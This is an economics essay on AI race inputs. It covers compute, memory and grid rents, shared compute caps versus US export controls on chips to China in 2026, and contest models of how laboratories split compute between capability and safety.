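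Some of Nvidia's rent may be moving to the memory makers. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the next quarter. On expected sales of $130 billion, a fall of three percentage points would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion. Higher memory prices are a plausible cause, although a new generation of chips can also cost more to make at first. Nvidia's large advance purchases of memory leave less for other chip designers, which raises their costs whether or not Nvidia intends it.

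### Power and grid connections

Electricity costs little compared with chips, so the scarce input is a fast grid connection. In the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a new power source took an average of five years to join the grid in 2023, compared with less than two between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers, which the grid needs to change the voltage, take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Before the pandemic they took one year. Manufacturers build each one to order and are short of skilled workers, so a higher price does little to speed up delivery.

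The owner of a site with an early grid connection can charge no more for it than the time saved is worth to the buyer. A year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre about $550 million, so a site that is ready a year before the alternatives is worth up to $5.5 million more per megawatt. Saving three months is worth $178 million for the whole data centre. Doubling the price of gas turbines, which some companies install on site to avoid waiting for the grid, would cost such a data centre $168 million. Turbine makers could therefore double their prices and still find buyers among companies that would save three months.

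Grid operators usually give out connections by queue rather than by price, so the rent doesn't show up in electricity bills. It goes to whoever already has a connected site or a place near the front of the queue, such as a landowner or a company that applied years ago. Waiting also costs money that nobody receives, because money already spent on land and construction earns nothing until the power arrives.

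| Input | What limits the supply | For how long | Who receives the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Factory capacity, and one dominant designer | Months for quantity, longer for market power | Nvidia and its suppliers |
| Memory for AI chips | Memory makers' capacity | Into 2028, if Nvidia's contracts are a guide | Memory makers |
| Grid connections | Approvals, transformers | Two to five years | Owners of connected sites, equipment makers |
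| Experienced researchers | Years of training and practice | Four to eight years for new doctorates | The researchers |
| Existing text | Nobody can write more of the past | Permanently | Publishers and other rights holders |

The waiting times in the table apply to the total supply of each input, but a laboratory willing to outbid the others can get more of any input sooner.

### When the owners are on one side

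Rent that stays inside a country isn't a loss to it. Suppose the two rivals are in different countries, all the chips come from companies in rival 1's country, and η is 1. Each laboratory spends 15 on compute, of which 7.5 is rent. Rival 1's country wins 50 on average, pays 25 for its laboratory's inputs and gets 15 back as chip makers' profits, so it keeps 40. Rival 2's country keeps 25, and 7.5 of what its laboratory spent went to rival 1's country as chip makers' profits.

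The odds are still even, because the laboratories care only about their own budgets. The odds would change if a government ran the laboratory and the chip makers as one organisation. Every chip the laboratory bought would raise the price the other country paid, and the extra profit would go to the combined organisation. If each side takes the other's purchases as given, the chip-making country buys twice as much compute as its rival and wins 60 per cent of the time. It would have the same advantage if its rival paid double for compute. No government runs its AI industry this way, but one that owned shares in its chip makers, or taxed their exports, would have part of the same incentive.

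Little of China's spending on data-centre chips now goes directly to Nvidia, and Mint reports that the company's forecast includes no such revenue from China. Some of the money reaches Nvidia indirectly, because Chinese companies rent its chips abroad and buy smuggled ones, but the foreign cloud company or smuggler keeps part of it. A country that bans chip sales to China gives up the income from direct sales, a cost to weigh against the ban's effect on the odds of winning the race.

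Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that many critical transformer parts come from China, so some of the money American companies spend on power also reaches their rival's economy. Most of the memory in AI chips comes from South Korean companies, which earn rent from one side of the race without taking part in it.

How the owners use the rent also matters. CNAS warns that "circular financing", in which companies in the industry fund one another's purchases, may further concentrate the market. If a chip maker invests its profits in one laboratory, the other laboratory's purchases help to finance its competitor. In the example, 7.5 of rival 2's money could reach rival 1 in this way. If rival 1 can already borrow all it wants, it would still spend 25, because the investment doesn't change what the next chip is worth to it. If it is short of cash, it will spend more, partly with rival 2's money.

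## Judging limits on one input: shared caps and export controls

A ban on chip sales limits only one rival's compute. A treaty that capped everyone's compute would instead keep two evenly matched laboratories level and save them both money.

### A cap that binds both rivals

Arbatskaya and Mialon compare a contest in which both rivals use every activity freely with the same contest after a low common cap on one activity. In the running example, the cap is on compute. When both laboratories have the same small amount, compute cancels out of the odds and decisiveness falls from 1 to 0.4, the combined decisiveness of researchers and data. Each laboratory then spends 10 instead of 25, still wins half the time, and keeps 40 on average instead of 25. Spending on researchers and data stays at 10, so the whole saving comes from compute.

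The table compares a race without a cap, in which rival 2 pays more for compute than rival 1, with a race under a tight cap, where the price of compute hardly matters.

| Situation | Each spends in total | Each spends on researchers and data | Rival 1 keeps | Rival 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, equal prices | 25 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| No cap, rival 2 pays double for compute | 23.9 | 9.6 | 36.3 | 15.8 |
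| No cap, rival 2 pays ten times as much | 16.0 | 6.4 | 63.9 | 4.0 |
| Tight common cap on compute | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

The cap cuts total spending in every case here. It would raise spending only if one rival were far stronger in the capped activity, because it would then even out a lopsided contest. In the example, a tight cap would raise total spending only if rival 2 paid more than about 31 times as much as rival 1 for compute.

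Spending on the other inputs rises only if the cap makes the contest more even. If the rivals pay equal prices, that spending doesn't change, so a government could not move money into research jobs by capping compute. Spending on the other inputs can fall if the cap makes the contest less even. If rival 2 pays double for compute but a quarter as much for researchers, the two differences cancel and the race is even. A cap on compute removes rival 1's advantage in compute but leaves rival 2's advantage in researchers, so rival 2 wins 60 per cent of the time and each laboratory cuts its spending on researchers and data from 10 to 9.6.

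Both rivals gain from a cap if neither has a big advantage in the capped input. If rival 2 pays twice as much for compute as rival 1, rival 1 would accept the cap because it would keep 40 instead of 36.3. It would refuse if rival 2 paid more than about 2.5 times as much, and at ten times as much the cap would reduce what it keeps by 24. A country with a large lead in compute therefore has little reason to sign a treaty capping it to save money.

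### Why each rival would break the cap

Even when both rivals gain from a cap, each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. Arbatskaya and Mialon's test compares the price of one more unit of the capped input with the expected winnings it would add for the cheat. With equal rivals, one more unit of compute adds 15 divided by the cap, and its price is 1. Each laboratory would therefore gain by cheating on any cap below 15. A cap of 15 or more has no effect because each would choose 15 anyway.

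With a cap of 5, each laboratory keeps 35 if both comply. If one secretly raises its compute to 13.7, it wins 65 per cent of the time and keeps 41, while the other keeps 20. A fine of 6 that was sure to be imposed would remove the gain from cheating, as would a fine of 12 if the chance of getting caught were one half. Repeating the race could also deter cheating. If any breach ended the agreement for good, the cheating laboratory would gain 6 once and then lose 10 in every later race, so it would comply if it valued each race at least three eighths as much as the one before.

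The temptation is strongest when the prize is large, the cap is tight, the capped input is influential and cheap, and the rivals are otherwise evenly matched. Two leading AI laboratories under a compute treaty would roughly fit these conditions, except that chips are expensive.

Fines and threats depend on someone noticing the breach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls already rely on being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting compute or combining many weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities, and a shared cap would need similar ones.

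### Substitutes and complements under a cap

Arbatskaya and Mialon's results hold for the Cobb-Douglas function. The next table varies the elasticity of substitution, σ, with equal prices and a common cap of 5, a third of what each laboratory would buy without the cap.

| Function | Each spends on researchers and data | Each keeps | Composite effort, compared with no cap | Worth of one more unit of compute to a cheat | Each keeps as the cap nears zero |
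|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 2 | 14.6 | 30.4 | 69% | 2.1 | 25 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 10 | 35 | 52% | 3.0 | 40 |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 6.4 | 38.6 | 41% | 3.7 | 50 |

If researchers can easily replace chips, laboratories respond to a cap on compute by hiring, and much of the saving disappears. At σ = 2, a complete ban on compute saves nothing, because the rivals compete just as hard with researchers and data, while the best cap is about 3.6 and saves each laboratory 5.6. If the inputs are complements, a cap on compute also reduces spending on the other inputs. This makes an agreement worth more to both sides, but it also increases the gain from cheating.

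### Limiting one rival: a price or a quota

A limit on one rival can be a quota or a higher price, such as a tax on its chips. In the last two rows of the table, rival 2 pays the normal price but has a quota, while rival 1 can buy as much as it likes.

| Limit on rival 2's compute | Rival 1's chance of winning | Rival 1 keeps | Rival 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Price 25 per cent higher | 53.3% | 28.5 | 21.8 |
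| Price doubled | 60.2% | 36.3 | 15.8 |
| Quota of 7.5, half the normal amount | 59.7% | 35.6 | 23.2 |
| Quota of 1.5, a tenth | 76.5% | 58.6 | 14.8 |

A doubled price and a halved quota have nearly the same effect on the odds, but rival 2 keeps 7 more under the quota because it pays the normal price for its chips. Under the higher price, that money goes to whoever collects the surcharge. Sellers might also collect it under a quota. One more chip would be worth 1.9 to rival 2, so a seller permitted to supply it could charge almost double the normal price.

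The two tables of gains show why the country that controls the chips may prefer export controls to a treaty. Rival 1 keeps 40 under the tightest shared cap, and more than that once a quota holds rival 2 below about 38 per cent of its normal compute. If the quota holds rival 2 to a tenth, rival 1 keeps 58.6. Rival 2 would much prefer the treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something in between, a Secure Chips Agreement that could loosen the controls on China if others could verify its assurances. In the model, the leader would lose money by agreeing, so it would need another reason to do so, such as fear of an accident or doubt that the quota will last.

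### The American rules

By late November 2026 the American controls on China combined a quota, a tax and an outright ban. Nvidia's newest chips remained banned. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lets officials review applications to export the H200, an older Nvidia chip, and similar models case by case. Previously, officials presumed they would refuse a licence. The rule, in force since 15 January, limits the chip's speed and memory bandwidth. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and exporters must certify that American orders will not suffer. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

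The tax came the day before. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States, and chips bound for China have to enter the country for testing. If the quota binds, the duty doesn't change the odds. In the example, a chip is worth 1.9 to a laboratory with half its normal compute, so the laboratory still buys its full quota when the duty raises the price to 1.25. Rival 2 pays the US Treasury 1.9 in total duty.

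The limit of half differs from the halved quota in the table because it applies to each chip model separately. American laboratories also buy newer chips that China can't have, so the true ratio is much less favourable to China.

A further rule closed a gap left by the January one. Chinese companies had been renting chips in other countries, and the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Chips going to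 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the final user is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

The threshold is about 750 H100 or H200 chips in a single data centre or linked group, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company that rented just under the limit from each of 100 unlinked data centres could therefore use nearly 75,000 chips. These would be awkward to use for one large training run but fine for thousands of small experiments.

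The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power.

### How many chips reached China

Chinese companies sought 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000, according to congressional figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The request exceeded ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China's total stock, though buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need.

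Each approved buyer could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The limit seems to have applied to each chip maker separately, because *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent and 75,000 AMD chips for a Tencent subsidiary. The records marked the orders as not shipped.

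Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue, and then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Chinese companies had ordered roughly 2 million H200s for $54 billion, or $27,000 each, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). At that price, $2.4 billion would buy at most 89,000 H200s.

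Another 600,000 or so were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. They would have cost about $16 billion, so either customers had not yet paid for most of them or one of the figures is wrong.

The main obstacle was in Beijing. In January, Chinese officials restricted H200 purchases to special cases such as university research, BGR reports. The government worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips pass through the United States, according to Engadget. By November, China had largely refused delivery, a Georgetown University researcher said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

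A model of a one-year race can't explain why a government would turn away a scarce input. The 600,000 chips would add about a fifth to China's stock. In the example, a fifth more compute raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 20 to 22 per cent if it has a tenth of its rival's compute. Beijing apparently valued a protected market for Chinese chip makers more than a gain of two percentage points.

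### Whether the controls slowed Chinese models

Nobody has a clean test of how limiting one input affects an AI race. Export controls on AI chips began in October 2022, but in the first years they still allowed substantial access to chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the early rules. The roughly constant capability gap that Epoch AI describes is therefore not clear evidence that limiting chips has little effect.

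There are signs that the controls have had a larger effect since then. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically, and quotes the head of Z.ai as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. But American companies' spending on data centres would have widened the compute gap even without controls, and the head of Z.ai has an incentive to complain about a shortage of chips.

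*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the opposite argument, made in a Brookings article published days after R1 came out, that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1.

The best data on this come from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards ways of saving compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. Chinese developers also used open language-model software more around major American policy announcements. Average weekly copies of each project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by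 0.012 for those associated with the United States, and the difference was greatest around export controls.

Jin and colleagues present these as associations. ChatGPT appeared within two months of the first controls, and Chinese companies that couldn't use it had a reason to turn to open models regardless of chip supplies. Comparing Chinese with American developers doesn't separate the effect of the controls from that of ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was available only to the Americans. A shift in research topics also doesn't show that Chinese laboratories ended up ahead of where they would have been with more chips.

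In the contest model, export controls could not have helped the laboratories they restricted, because a laboratory with plenty of chips can look for compute-saving methods too. Scarcity helps only if managers had been overlooking worthwhile methods. That may happen when funding is plentiful, but it is a lot to assume about a whole industry. More plausibly, scarcity led researchers to look for different methods, which recovered part of the loss.

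Recovering all of it would be hard. Under Cobb-Douglas, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute needs methods that make its chips ten times as effective, and the rival must not adopt them. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so rivals can use them too. Epoch AI observes that a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a trick. Shared methods can still help the follower when compute and researchers are complements. At σ = 0.5, a method that doubles the effectiveness of everyone's chips raises the follower's chance from 13.5 to 17.1 per cent, because the leader was less short of compute and so gains less.

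### Ways round a quota, and replies to it

The calculations above assume that a quota holds. Smuggling weakens it by adding a supplier who charges more. If rival 2 has a quota of 7.5 and smugglers sell at 1.5 times the normal price, it buys until it has 9.9 units and wins 44 per cent of the time instead of 40. So the smugglers' markup limits how much a quota can hurt a rival, and enforcement works by raising that markup. The American government has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed also sold Chinese companies computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, so it may have provided both ways round the controls.

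Remote access makes up nearly a quarter of China's compute supply. If the November rule ended it, a laboratory that started with a tenth of its rival's compute would have a 17 per cent chance of winning, down from 20. The effect could be larger if the chips went to its rivals. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, The Vanguard USA reports, but Nvidia's interim chief executive said other customers' orders would make up the loss. In the example, if total supply is fixed at 30 and rival 2 is capped at 7.5, rival 1 gets the other 22.5 and wins 66 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if it had bought only what it wanted at the normal price.

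The model also leaves out retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If a shortage of such materials made rival 1's compute 25 per cent more expensive while rival 2 still paid double, rival 1's chance of winning would fall from 60 to 57 per cent. Rival 1's chip makers and other industries would also bear costs that the model doesn't include.

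Time probably matters most, because researchers may learn to work with fewer chips, which raises σ, and a shortage creates a market for domestic chip makers. With a quota of half its normal compute, rival 2 would pay at most 1.9 times the normal price for another chip, so a domestic maker whose chips cost twice as much for the same performance would sell none. With a quota of a tenth, rival 2 would pay up to about seven times the normal price. A tighter quota therefore harms rival 2 more now but does more to fund domestic replacements for the missing chips.

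American officials seem to have reasoned this way when they allowed H200 sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they concluded that selling China an older chip could slow its push for chip independence without giving up the American lead. In mid-November Trump suggested doing the same with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200's, in two or three years. But the plan works only if Chinese companies can buy the chips, and Beijing has kept most of the chips out. Chinese chip makers aimed to triple the country's output in 2026, from a small base. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and is far less sure about the years after that.

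## Dividing the inputs between speed and safety

Caps, taxes and subsidies on compute also change how dangerous a race is. A laboratory can use the same chips to make a system stronger or safer, so a change in the price of chips may alter how much it does of each.

### Buying performance and safety with the same compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model rivals that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. They leave out researchers and data, partly for simplicity and partly because companies can adjust their computing capacity more easily than their staff when prices change. Performance p and safety s are

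p = B · X_p^b

s = A · X_s^a · p^(−θ)

where X_p and X_s are the compute a laboratory puts into each activity, and A and B are constants. (Jensen and colleagues write α and β for a and b.) The exponents a and b are the returns to scale: if a is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its safety. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder safety gets as systems get stronger. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the laboratory does more safety work. θ can also be negative, for example if customers only buy self-driving cars that are safe.

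Laboratory 1 wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), where p is performance, so b measures how decisive compute is. A laboratory with safety s avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s). In the main version of the model, any laboratory can cause a disaster, which destroys the prize and may impose a further loss on everyone. A laboratory's safety therefore benefits its rivals as well as itself, unlike its performance.

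Jensen gives an example of the result in *Safety and performance with competing managers*. Two companies each earn 1 if both are careful. A risky action triples a company's payoff but has a 50% chance of leaving both with nothing. If only one company takes the risk, it earns 1.5 on average and the other earns 0.5. If both do, each earns 0.75 on average. Each company does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, so both take it and end up worse off than if they had been careful.

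### When cheaper compute makes the race safer

Jensen and colleagues could not solve the full model with algebra, so they solved it numerically. Their program starts with a guess at every rival's spending, finds each rival's best reply to the others, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. The method isn't guaranteed to converge, though they report that it works well in practice. They tested each claim at many combinations of parameters, so the claims are well checked but not proved.

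Their first claim is that, with identical rivals, a higher price of compute makes the race safer if and only if θ > a/b. (The paper's introduction gives the condition the other way round, but the formulas support this version.)

Each laboratory's spending on safety and on performance depends on the price of compute only through s. If the price doubles, the same money buys half as much compute for each activity. Halving safety compute multiplies s by 2^(−a). Halving performance compute makes the system weaker and so easier to make safe, which multiplies s by 2^(θb). Safety therefore rises if θb is larger than a. The laboratories then adjust their spending, but this doesn't reverse the change in safety.

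The next table uses the running example's prize of 100, with a = b = 1 and no cost of disaster beyond the lost prize. In each row, A is chosen to give each laboratory a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster at the normal price, so the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. All these numbers are invented.

| θ | Both pay half price | Both pay the normal price | Both pay double | Only one pays half price |
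|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 19.0% | 26.9% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 19.0% | 15.7% | 20.0% |

When both laboratories pay half price at θ = 2, each uses 2.3 times as much compute on safety as before. But each also uses 1.7 times as much on performance, which makes safety 2.8 times as hard to achieve, so the race gets more dangerous.

Whether to make compute cheaper therefore depends on three exponents that nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments in which performance follows a power law in compute, but much less evidence that safety does too. One study they cite found that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improve at similar rates as the models grow. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ, the exponent that matters most.

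### Subsidising one laboratory

If laboratories lose something beyond the prize in a disaster, a large enough subsidy to one of them makes a disaster as unlikely as one likes, whatever the returns to scale, because the favoured laboratory gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. The condition matters because the other laboratory can also cause a disaster. In the example at θ = 0, where the laboratories lose only the prize, the chance of disaster is 17.4 per cent when one laboratory pays half price for compute, but 18.8 per cent when it pays a quarter of the price. In the second case the other laboratory has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, so it has little reason to protect the prize.

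Small subsidies can increase the risk. At θ = 2, halving one laboratory's price raises the chance of disaster to 20 per cent, and cutting the price to a tenth lowers that chance only to 18.5 per cent.

Which laboratory to subsidise also depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues compared two rivals, one of which got twice the performance from the same compute. When θ was high, subsidising the more productive rival was safer than subsidising the other, because widening its lead reduced the pressure on it. At the highest values of θ they tried, giving no subsidy was safest. When θ was low, it was better to subsidise the less productive rival. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive rival is better for every θ above −1.

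Subsidising the more cautious laboratory is reliably safer only when the winner alone can cause a disaster and the other laboratory believes safety to be far easier than it is. When the difference in beliefs is modest, or when caution means fearing a disaster more, subsidising the less cautious laboratory is often better, because it would cut more corners to catch up than the cautious one would.

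### Dividing a fixed budget

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold each firm's resources fixed and model only how it divides them between speed and safety. More speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first but leaves less for safety. They find that splitting the same industry resources among more firms leads firms to put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does.

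They also find that each firm can expect to gain from AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level, but that with more firms, each expects to lose and races anyway. In an account from the university where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe just the same, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris (2026)).

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, and it follows that they make AGI more dangerous when there are many.

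A much simpler model, invented here for illustration, shows how this can happen. Each firm puts a fraction f of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, and if it reaches AGI first, the chance of doom is f. The winner gets 100 if there is no doom, and every firm loses 100 if there is. Firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and a firm that put everything into speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI.

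| Number of firms | Each firm's average payoff when AGI arrives | Chance of doom | Chance of doom if every firm has ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | −15 | 27.4% | 29.1% |

With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI and hurries partly to get it sooner. If resources are plentiful, AGI will come soon anyway, so the firms gain less by hurrying and can put more into safety. With six firms, each expects AGI to make it worse off and holds back partly to delay it. Plentiful resources also reduce the benefit of holding back, because the other five will develop AGI soon anyway.

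Splitting the two firms' original resources among six firms would raise the chance of doom from 23.9 to 26.2 per cent and total speed by about 10 per cent.

### Whether to subsidise compute

The two models can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two laboratories compete, and safety gets much harder to achieve as systems get stronger. Under Jensen and colleagues' condition, cheaper compute for both laboratories makes the race more dangerous. Under Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result, more resources for both make it safer if the critical number of laboratories is above two.

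The two models disagree because they hold different things fixed. Jensen and colleagues fix the price of inputs and let rivals choose how much to buy, so a laboratory that does less safety work saves money. The race in their model happens once, so nobody gains by delaying it. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm uses everything it has on speed or safety, so it can't save money. This is closer to the situation of a laboratory that can't get more chips for a few months, while a fixed price is the better description over several years.

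In the simplified model above, doubling a firm's resources for both activities leaves the chance of doom unchanged, which corresponds to θ = a/b in the other model. The simplified model's results come entirely from firms' wish to bring AGI forward or delay it. A subsidy would cause both effects at once, and a government would need to know θ and the number of serious competitors to predict the outcome. The same applies in reverse to a shared cap on compute.

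Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Jensen, summarising the earlier work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, is sceptical about price changes on their own and prefers discounts for laboratories that pass a safety audit. That seems the better idea because it rewards safety directly and doesn't depend on guessing how laboratories will divide cheaper chips between speed and safety, though it requires auditors who can recognise safety.

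Requiring laboratories to devote more compute to safety may not be enough if they stay free to race. In Gan's racing model, making all three laboratories devote 25 per cent of their compute to safety, five times the starting share, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on capability research, chosen to suit all three, lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption of the scenario, but the comparison shows how much of the risk in the model comes from speed.

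Laboratories also use compute to serve customers, which the other two models omit. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research delays the finished system and the extra service it would bring. In his baseline, research is the better source if customers would get less than 63.5 per cent of the compute once the system was finished. If paying customers get as little compute as in Anthropic's 2026 accounts, he finds that research is the better source even if customers could use all the compute that research released.

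### Safety work may need different people and data

The main objection to both models is that they treat speed and safety as two uses of the same resource. Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes biologists, and a laboratory can't turn its chip engineers into biologists by changing its budget. If safety relies more on people, moving chips into it adds little safety effort. Suppose safety effort is Cobb-Douglas, with input shares of 0.2 for compute, 0.6 for researchers and 0.2 for data. A laboratory that quadruples its safety compute and changes nothing else then raises its safety effort by only 32 per cent. With these shares, OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence would have raised safety effort by less than it seems, unless hiring kept pace.

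*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* can accommodate the objection if each activity has its own composite. A higher price of compute then makes the race safer if

θ > (a × compute's share in safety work) / (b × compute's share in capability work)

When the shares are equal, this is the same as the earlier condition. With shares of 0.2 and 0.6 and a = b, θ only has to exceed one third. The table uses θ = 0.5, which lies between the two thresholds, and takes its other values from the example above. At the starting prices, the chance of disaster is 19 per cent in both columns.

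| Change for both laboratories | Safety work has the same shares as capability work (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Safety work has shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute costs twice as much | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| Compute costs half as much | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Researchers cost half as much | 18.1% | 16.4% |

If the objection is right, subsidising compute is slightly harmful, and subsidising researchers helps only if it brings in more of them instead of just raising their pay.

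In the extreme case, safety uses none of the racers' inputs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose only how fast to develop, while safety advances at its own pace. The risk depends on how far the stronger system is ahead of safety. Even if safety advances almost as fast as firms can develop, both firms racing is still an equilibrium. In such a model, a compute subsidy can only speed up development.

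A laboratory could test the objection with its own accounts. It would assign every project to capability or safety, add up what each group spent on compute, staff and data, and use the spending shares to estimate each group's input shares. Randomised trials of extra chips and extra people, run separately on safety and capability teams, would give better estimates.

Sorting the projects is difficult because, as Gan points out, safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and legitimate safety work can advance capability. The laboratory should therefore calculate the shares twice, counting the doubtful projects first as safety and then as capability. If compute's share in safety work is well below its share in capability work both times, the objection holds.

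Measuring θ would take another experiment, in which the same safety team applies the same method and budget to AI models of different strength. If the failure rate after treatment rises with the model's strength, θ is above zero. But researchers would have to be able to provoke and count the failures, such as a model helping with a forbidden request. The contest models above are about disasters that nobody has observed, and θ could be quite different for those.
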